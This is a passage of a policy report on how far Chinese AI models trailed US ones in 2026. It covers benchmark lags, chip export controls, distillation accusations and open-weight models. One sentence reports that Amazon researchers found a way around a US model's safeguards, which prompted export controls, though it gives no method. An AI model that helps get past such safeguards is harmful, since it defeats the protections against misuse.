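| Model | Country | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Progress Index | ECI |
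|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 65 | 368 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | US | 62 | – | In the top two |
| MiniMax-M4 | China | 47 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 337 | – |

The figure of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra adds the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) to GPT-6 Astra's 57. The two US models top the ECI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). There don't appear to be published ECI scores for K3.1 Pro or Alibaba's new closed model, Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max can't have scored above 47 on the Intelligence Index in early December, because MiniMax-M4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time.

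That ranking comes from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), in which the Chinese site Huxiu reported on 8 December that no Chinese model was left in the top ten. Huxiu also says the gap had grown from four points in January to 18, but that comparison is unreliable because the index had changed its tests several times. Its comparison of late October with early December is sound because it uses only version 5 of the index. Over that period, the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

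K3's price advantage had not lasted either. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. The best US model was expensive, though, at $26.54 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

The best recent estimate of the gap in months is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. For each major open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, looked up when a closed model had first reached its score on the Progress Index. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights and 93 days before the article. The lag when the weights came out was 95 days for K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka counts from the release of the weights,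 but customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from 23 October, and counted from that date its lag would be 52 days.

The Progress Index may overstate K3.1 Pro's capabilities. It puts the model level with Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond and K3.1 Pro scored 37%. In autumn, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber, about twice Raschka's figure.

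The lag in months was short partly because US models had started improving faster. The best US score on the ECI in June was Fable 5's 160. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new US best of 174, for Fable 5.2, in *The Epoch Brief*. US developers had gained as much in five months as they had recently been gaining in a year. Epoch AI changed its method between the two scores, but that moved scores by only about one point on average.

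Raschka's comparison allows a rough estimate of the ECI gap in December. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166. If K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1 on the ECI, it would be eight points behind Fable 5.2, nearly the same score gap as in January. The lag would be about three months, down from seven to nine in January. K3 scored lower on the ECI than its other results had suggested, so K3.1 Pro is probably more than eight points behind.

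### Do unreleased models count?

All of these lags are measured from a US model's release, which can come long after the model is first used. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had it by 24 February 2026, and the company launched it in a restricted program on 7 April. It was still not available to the public when K3 came out, and RANE (2026) pointed out that the rankings in which K3 did well did not include Mythos Preview.

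Counting Mythos Preview widens the gap between K3 and the best US model only slightly, from 4.5 to 5.5 ECI points, because Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, one point above Fable 5. Neither this estimate nor the cyber tests support Fortune's (2026) description of K3 as a "Mythos-level model".

It has a larger effect on how long a Chinese model took to reach that level. If K3.1 Pro did so on 23 October, as its results on the Progress Index suggest, it was 4.5 months behind Fable 5, 6.5 months behind the restricted launch of Mythos Preview, and eight months behind the day Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos. Scaling01 had forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and June 2027, so either Moonshot beat the early end of that forecast by two months or the Progress Index overrates K3.1 Pro.

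In the spring, the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the lag at under two months, excluding Mythos, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored a US model from February. A reply put it at around six months because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

US policy also affected release dates. According to Fortune, the government told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first, and temporarily placed export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials delayed the public release of the latest US models by several weeks, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Nightly. That is about as long as the entire gap Fedasiuk described, so the size of that gap may partly reflect the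 delays.

Which models to count depends on which kind of lead is being measured. A company can only buy models that are on sale, so unreleased ones are irrelevant to it. But they matter a lot to a government worried about hacking or about AI that speeds up AI research.

A company can claim to have almost anything in its laboratory, so a reasonable rule is to count a model only from the day outsiders test it. Mythos Preview would then count from April, when UK AISI measured its hacking ability. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would not count in July, although Scaling01 guessed that they had already finished training and may well have been right. The same rule applies to Chinese developers.

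Developers can also hold back an ability when they release a model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to Maier, the company measured how well the model could write working exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. A cyber test of K3.1 Pro will therefore understate what Moonshot can build, and part of any measured gap will result from Moonshot's decision to limit the model.

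### A lead that disappears for a few weeks

The US lead on the general rankings never quite disappeared in 2026. K3 was third on the Intelligence Index in July, and K3.1 Pro was behind Opus 5.5 in October. The US did lose first place to K3 in one skill, front-end coding.

The lag is always shortest on the day a Chinese model comes out. Suppose Chinese developers release a new best model every 100 days, and each one matches a US model that is 60 days old. The lag grows from 60 days at each launch to 160 just before the next, and averages 110. Journalists write most about the lag at launches, so readers will mostly see the 60-day figure. Raschka's figures for K3.1 Pro, 64 days in early November and 93 in early December, show the same growth.

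Something similar had happened several times before. According to SemiAnalysis, the French open-weight model Mixtral seemed to be approaching GPT-4 in December 2023, before OpenAI moved ahead with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A year later DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's combined score, but by then OpenAI had released o1. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls this "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep learning to do more valuable tasks just as open models master the previous ones.

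A short loss of the lead would matter more if the rival could gain something lasting from it, such as customers who stay. It could also be a warning, as Axios argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if US companies moved ahead again. Raschka's numbers support this, since the lag when the weights came out fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But the US companies also recovered quickly, and by December they were further ahead on the Intelligence Index than when version 5 began.

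## How far Chinese progress depends on US chips and models

At the end of 2026, Chinese models were a few months behind the best US models, although China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. American technology may be part of the reason the gap was so small. Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled US chips, and US developers accuse them of training their models on answers from American models.

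A Chinese model that matches a US model can do the same work even if its developers relied on US chips or models, but that reliance affects China's later progress. A developer that learns from each new US model can stay close behind for years without taking the lead, and could fall back if it lost access. A developer with its own research and chips has a better chance of overtaking US companies. Kratsios's sentence about the gap could describe either case.

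### A tenth of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips, which suggests that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

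A Chinese estimate implies a US advantage in computing capacity of about two to one, compared with seven to one in Epoch AI's data. In September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global capacity at 21% and the US share at 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). Wu's figures may include ordinary servers as well as AI chips, which would make them a poor guide to who can train the largest models.

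Customs records show where a chip went but not who uses it. American chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data center don't count toward China's 10% share, so Chinese developers probably have more computing power than that figure suggests.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite US controls. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If China has a tenth of that, 100,000 smuggled H100s would add about 6% to its computing power. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that smuggling is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries, but a few thousand extra chips could make a big difference to a single startup.

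The US advantage is even larger at single sites, which matter because developers train big models on many linked chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

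Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of that market. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave these figures to a House committee in April.

The change in market share overstates the growth of Chinese chipmaking, because US controls were also removing Nvidia's chips from the market. Suppose China once bought 90 Nvidia chips for every 10 of its own. If controls cut the 90 to 14, the Chinese share would rise from 10% to about 42% even if China made no more chips than before.

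Production plans are better evidence of growth, though the companies may not meet them. Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own chips.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, estimates that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. At the current ratio, 750,000 Huawei chips would have the computing power of 150,000 top US chips. If the ratio reaches 17, Huawei would need more than three times as many chips to match the same number of American ones.

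Huawei tries to compensate by linking hundreds of chips into one system. Chan thinks these systems perform well but use more power than comparable US ones. McGuire thinks the strategy is failing because Huawei can't make enough chips.

The main obstacle is manufacturing. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Chinese factories use older machines and repeat the printing steps, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. According to Chan, the factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but a commercial version is probably years away.

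Chinese developers are also limited by money, and would have less computing power than their US rivals even if Washington lifted every export control. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Alibaba's annual budget is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

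The US also depends on other countries for its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's, so American companies lead more in chip design and in the number of chips they can buy than in manufacturing.

### The H200 rule

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It halted some Nvidia exports in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to stay within US limits, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In the week of Kratsios's House hearing, the Commerce Department published a rule allowing sales of the H200, a stronger chip but not Nvidia's best.

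Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican who favored the sales, asked Kratsios about them. In Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were still off limits to China. He said the rule capped exports at 50% of the volume sold to US customers, and that Nvidia could export none unless American companies had enough. Chinese companies could use the chips only in China, so they could not buy H200s for a data center in Malaysia.

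If US customers bought a million H200s, the cap would still let China buy 500,000, or a third of the combined total. Kratsios didn't say over what period the government would count US purchases. A cap based on each year's US sales would shrink as American companies moved to newer chips, while one based on all US sales to date would not.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, objected that the H200 "is not trivial". He said it could help design nuclear and biological weapons and plan military logistics, and asked how the administration would prevent such uses after delivery. Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips" capable of such work. Foster responded, "That they have stolen, yeah", and added that more chips would be better for them. Kratsios said the government could see who the end users were when they applied for a license. Foster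 doubted that it could tell whether a customer who claimed to be developing drugs was really making nerve agents. Kratsios again pointed to the chips China already had.

His answer is more convincing for uses such as planning supply routes than for developing frontier models. Planning supply routes may take only a modest number of chips, and if China already has enough, extra H200s would change little. But frontier developers keep finding uses for more computing power, and Chinese developers complain of a shortage.

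On the same day, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, presented evidence of that shortage to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He argued that a lack of advanced chips was the main thing preventing China from overtaking the US in AI. Selling H200s to China, he said, would relieve the shortage, help China's military, and help Chinese companies take customers from American AI developers and cloud providers.

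Pottinger quoted Chinese AI leaders who had met at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of becoming the world's leading AI company within five years. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu AI (Z.ai), said the gap with the US "may not be narrowing" and might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said production capacity was the main bottleneck.

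These remarks fit badly with the headline that China was rapidly catching up. Epoch AI's data on computing power support the executives, though executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise had a reason to stress China's speed when he called the country "nanoseconds behind".

Pottinger also rejected the idea that cheap access to US chips would make China dependent on them. He quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and eventually to take the lead. Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the sales policy, but McCormick feared that a bill called the GAIN Act would restrict exports too much. Kratsios took no position on the bill, but said the Commerce Department already had the authority it needed.

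### From "trivial" sales to none

The rule had little effect in the first half of 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 two days later. Whatever chips Moonshot used, legal H200 sales can't explain much of the progress that alarmed American commentators.

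The Chinese government was partly responsible for the delay. In August it began allowing deliveries case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James writes that each company's US license probably covered up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's account that Chinese companies could use H200s only inside China.

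Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, or more than a tenth of Huawei's planned output for the year. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

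On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast included no further licensed sales. Huang had long argued for such sales, and in April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He had also helped arrange for the chips to pass through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

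Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. This poses a different problem for export controls than smuggling does, because the chips never have to enter China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this remote access as a loophole in restrictions that covered only physical sales.

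In mid-November, the administration moved to close the loophole with an interim rule that requires overseas data centers serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Sellers also face new license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expects much closer scrutiny of sales to outside data centers.

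Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and the Commerce Department issued it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The House had already passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, and senators were considering others that would let Congress review chip licenses or require the government to track exported chips.

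### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. The student reads each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on a token is:

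error = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. The error is 0.69 if the student assigned 50% and 0.11 if it assigned 90%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average error, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would.

Training a model on another model's answers is much cheaper than discovering good answers independently, and developers routinely do it with their own models. US companies object when a competitor uses their models this way without permission, usually through fake accounts.

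Distillation can raise test scores faster than general ability, because the student model improves most on questions like the ones its developer chose for training. Suppose a student solves 40% of all kinds of tasks before distillation, and afterward solves 80% of the familiar kinds and 45% of the unfamiliar ones. On a public test where 80% of the questions are familiar, its score rises by 33 points, to 73%. In a job where 20% of the tasks are familiar, its success rate rises by 12 points, to 52%.

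Weak results on held-out tests are consistent with distillation but don't prove it, since tuning a model to public tests with a developer's own data can have the same effect. A distilled model may also lack abilities that are withheld from the original model's outputs. The Decoder suggests this explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation became a major subject in Congress within weeks of Kratsios's January hearing, where it had not come up. In a 12 February memo to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models' abilities. Google published its own warning the same day, and Anthropic followed on 23 February.

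The committee held a hearing on 16 April called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, summarized the allegations in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. According to Mahmood, Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI reported that distillers were also using its models to filter training data and to replace human graders.

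Anthropic's figures are the most specific evidence, though they come from its own records and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and all the others combined accounted for fewer than four million. Yet Moonshot's model came closer to the US frontier in July than any other Chinese model, so the number of exchanges doesn't predict which developer does best.

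If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, less than 1% of the trillions that developers use to train a frontier model. The answers could still have a large effect, because developers use distilled answers mostly late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model's behavior considerably.

The older case against DeepSeek is more circumstantial. The Select Committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood points out that V3, the model underlying R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is good evidence that V3's training data included ChatGPT's answers, but DeepSeek could have collected them from the web, where they are common, without querying OpenAI's models.

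Mahmood's most ambitious argument is that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distillation, which would explain why Chinese models always trail by a few months. He thinks independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a regular lag. But the lag isn't very regular, ranging from four to 14 months in Epoch AI's comparison. Chinese developers could also trail steadily because they read the same research as everyone else and need a few months to reproduce what a US company has shown to be possible. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has sped up Chinese AI.

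Chan, who testified at the same hearing, took the distillation campaigns seriously but thought they could not fully explain China's progress. Chinese developers publish new methods that American researchers recognize as advances. DeepSeek, for example, designed a less compute-intensive way for a model to select which parts of a long text to attend to, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its parameters in four bits each, which makes it cheaper to run. Training on another model's answers can teach a model how to respond, but those answers don't reveal how to design features like these.

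Stolen documents could reveal such designs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI technology in 2022 and 2023. The case proves that such theft happens, but not that any leading Chinese model depended on it.

### Would cutting off access widen the gap?

Both readings of China's progress contain some truth, so it matters how fast Chinese developers would improve without American help. Suppose China is three months behind and US models keep improving at a steady pace. Within a year of losing access, the lag would grow to 6.6 months if Chinese developers alone could manage 70% of that pace, but only to 3.6 months if they could manage 95%. Nobody has measured what pace they could manage. A ban on remote access or a better defense against distillation could affect the next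 model a Chinese company trains, while limits on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect.

The US advantage in computing power has grown, but so far China has not fallen steadily further behind in AI. Chan thinks Chinese developers have kept up through some combination of efficient design, smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Efficient design would still be possible under tighter controls, and would probably improve. The other three methods would become harder, which is the best reason to expect controls to widen the gap for at least a few years.

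US export controls may encourage China to become self-reliant. Chan argues that US restrictions in Trump's first term and in 2022 and 2023 pushed Chinese officials to speed up their plans for a domestic chip industry, and brought Chinese AI developers and chipmakers closer together. Controls could therefore strengthen Chinese chipmaking later, even if they slow Chinese AI now. Chan would keep the controls but put more effort into American AI itself.

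Pottinger replies that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. By his account, Beijing has put an estimated $145 billion into chips since 2014, years before the main controls, and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. The H200 episode supports him. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing rationed them, which it would be unlikely to do if access to American technology were enough to make it stop developing its own.

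Controls can still affect Chinese chipmaking. A government can subsidize factories, but it can't easily make companies prefer worse chips, and Chinese developers adapt their software to Huawei's products sooner when they can't get Nvidia's. The H200 sales were probably too brief to show which effect is stronger.

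## Open-weight models and worldwide use

The country with the best AI models may not have the most widely used ones. Companies also consider price, privacy and whether they can run a model on their own machines, so they may choose one several months behind the frontier. When Kratsios describes a gap, he is mostly comparing who has the best technology, while his export program is meant to win users.

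### "Because they are behind"

At the January hearing, Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, said China was starting to take the lead in open-weight models. She said it had more than a dozen on the market, while American companies had mostly focused on closed ones. Users can adapt an open-weight model with their own data and keep that data private by running the model themselves. Biggs thought this gave China a large advantage with the many countries and companies that prefer to work this way.

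Kratsios replied that America's competitors emphasize open models "because they are behind". He said a developer with a "suboptimal model" gives it away to gain as many users as it can. But according to Lima-Strong's transcript, he also told Biggs that open models have tremendous benefits and that many countries in the export program would probably want them. He wanted the US to have "a viable American option" and hoped that startups such as Reflection would release open frontier models during 2026.

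His explanation makes good economic sense. A developer can charge a high price for a model that does something no other model can, and would lose that income by publishing the weights. It gives up less by publishing a model that does what several others already do, because it can't charge much more than its costs for that model.

Being behind can't be the whole explanation, though, because Alibaba is also behind and doesn't publish its top models. The table uses Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

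| Developer | Model | Released | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 144.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | Closed | 149.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |

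Alibaba was well behind the US frontier when it released both of its closed models, and it also kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026. Qwen3-Max wasn't clearly better than the open model Alibaba had published two months earlier. But it may have cost far more to train, which would have given Alibaba more reason to charge for it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training it took three times as much computing.

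OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. A leading company can therefore release weights too, as long as it holds back its best model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, have published their best models, and Kratsios's explanation fits them better than it fits Alibaba.

### Other reasons to give a model away

A shortage of chips is another possible reason. A developer needs computing power to answer users' questions as well as to train models. If it has enough chips to serve 10 million people and 50 million want its model, it has to turn most of them away. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve them, often on American chips that the developer couldn't buy. The developer may earn nothing from those users, but it gains a reputation and a community of programmers who know its models.

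Mahmood (2026) argues that Chinese companies know they lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly with American ones. On this account, Chinese developers are behind, as Kratsios said, but in chips, and they might keep publishing their weights even after their models caught up. The chip shortage could also help explain why Alibaba behaves differently, since it runs a large cloud business and has more computing capacity of its own than a startup like Moonshot.

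Price competition also encourages developers to publish their weights. Once one developer has published a good model, any hosting company can offer it for a little more than the cost of running it. Another developer then struggles to charge much for a closed model of similar quality, so it has less to lose by publishing too. This would explain why the practice spread among Chinese companies with similar models. Moonshot still tries to earn money from its own service. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, so it had no competition from other hosts during that time.

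China's government encourages open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. That policy may make publishing weights more attractive, but it can't by itself explain why Alibaba and Moonshot, which both operate under it, made different choices about their best models.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed offers only temporary protection from rivals, and that publishing research helps a company attract talented people. Such statements are partly advertising, but DeepSeek did publish the weights of V3, R1 and V4.

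Kratsios is probably right that developers lose less by giving away weaker models. He is less persuasive when he treats giving them away as a sign of weakness, because a developer that gains users this way may keep them after its models improve.

### Open against closed, China against the US

Mistaking the gap between open and closed models for the gap between China and the US makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over nearly the same period.

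One reason for the difference is that many open-weight models aren't Chinese. Meta, Google and the French company Mistral have all published weights. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 128.1 on the index as Epoch AI calculated it in 2025. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.5. Open-weight models were close to the frontier that summer partly because of an American company. Conversely, a closed Chinese model such as Qwen3-Max counts toward China's position but not that of open models.

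By 2026 the two comparisons involved nearly the same models. The leading open-weight model was DeepSeek-V3.2, then Kimi K2.5, then Z.ai's GLM-5.1, and then Kimi K2.6, all of them Chinese. For about a week around the start of April, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, but it was less than a point ahead of Kimi K2.5.

Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. That is still well short of seven months, and much of the remaining difference comes from how it defined catching up. It compared models day by day, as it had for China, but replaced the one-point rule with a test based on random samples of its benchmark results, in which a result could appear more than once or not at all. It recalculated every model's score for each sample and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5%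 of the samples.

This is a generous rule. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, the open-weight model could be about 2.5 points behind (1.645 × 1.5) and still come out ahead in 5% of samples. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, that gap is about two months of progress.

Epoch AI also calculated the lag under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's. Under this rule the lag was six months, two months longer than under the looser rule and close to Epoch AI's estimate for China. The average gap in scores, which doesn't depend on either rule, was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11.

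### What counts as use

Kratsios told Biggs that, by some metrics, OpenAI's open-weight model was among the most downloaded in the world. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was almost six points behind DeepSeek-V3.2 on the ECI. If Kratsios was right, popularity doesn't follow ability very closely. Many users may be better served by a smaller or more familiar model than by a stronger one.

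Downloads are an uneven measure of use. One company might download a model once and serve a million customers, while a programmer's automated tests might download the same model a thousand times in a week. Download rankings also leave out closed models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. China could lead in downloads even if most people in the world used American AI.

In 2025, Fist, of the Institute for Progress think tank, testified to the House Science Committee that people had used DeepSeek's free chatbot app more than 800 million times that March. That is about 26 million uses a day, but it doesn't show how many people used the app. There would have been about 40 million users if they opened it an average of 20 times that month, or 160 million if they opened it five times. The count also leaves out people who used DeepSeek's models through other companies. It dates from just after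 the app topped the download charts, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's popularity in late 2026.

Some hosting services report how much text each model processes, which is a better measure of work done. But a single AI agent writing software can process more text in a day than hundreds of people chatting, so a model popular with programmers will rank high even if few people use it. Models on private servers don't appear in these figures, and privacy is one of the main reasons for choosing an open-weight model.

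National shares are even harder to measure, because several countries can supply parts of the same service. A Brazilian hospital group, for example, might run one of Alibaba's open-weight models on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud company. This would raise China's share of downloads and the US share of revenue, and Alibaba might earn nothing. Neither figure would count the hospitals' patients. Biggs's dozen Chinese models is a count of products, and a country can publish many models that hardly anyone uses.

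The best evidence for Kratsios's purposes would be a breakdown, by country and by layer of the AI stack, of whose chips, cloud services and models governments and companies rely on. A single figure for "share of world AI" would not show whether the United States leads in one layer and trails in another.

### Huawei and the American AI Exports Program

The administration's main answer to Chinese competition abroad is the American AI Exports Program. In September 2025, Kratsios called building and exporting the American AI stack the most important part of the AI Action Plan, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The stack consists of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Kratsios wanted American products in place around the world before China could make enough chips to export its own.

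Kratsios's precedent for this is Huawei's success with 5G, the mobile network technology. He told the House that China had made a concentrated effort to spread its 5G standards and sell Huawei equipment to poorer countries. His warnings about back doors came after "the damage had already been done". He told the senators that this time America had competitive technology to sell.

The comparison works best for hardware. A country that builds its data centers around one company's chips has to rewrite software and retrain staff to change supplier, much as a phone company does when it replaces network equipment. Models are easier to replace. A customer can often run a Chinese open-weight model and an American one on the same server, compare them and switch within days, though switching takes longer if the customer has adapted a model to its own data. Being first therefore offers less protection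 in models than it did in 5G, for China as well as for the US.

Kratsios told Nick Begich that most countries need only enough computing power to run existing models for their hospitals, governments and consumers. The program would offer packages small and cheap enough for that. If most customers want to run models rather than train them, open-weight models are an obvious choice, so the lack of a leading American one is more of a problem for the program.

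In January 2026 the government had not yet asked companies for proposals. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. The program had a new name by then, because the administration now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Nineteen companies anchor the consortia, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

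Each consortium had to offer a package covering every layer of the stack. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority when the government refers projects for federal financing. Applications opened on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can seek support for single deals without offering the full stack. The department is also setting up an office as the main gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

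The consortia are approved sellers, but that doesn't mean anyone has bought from them. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if one of those governments buys more under the program, Salesforce might have made the sale anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned of this in June in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urging the administration to use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue regardless.

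The largest recent export deal is far bigger than the small packages Kratsios described. In late November, Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement describes the deal as an agreement between governments, so it shouldn't count as a result of the export program without evidence that the program helped.

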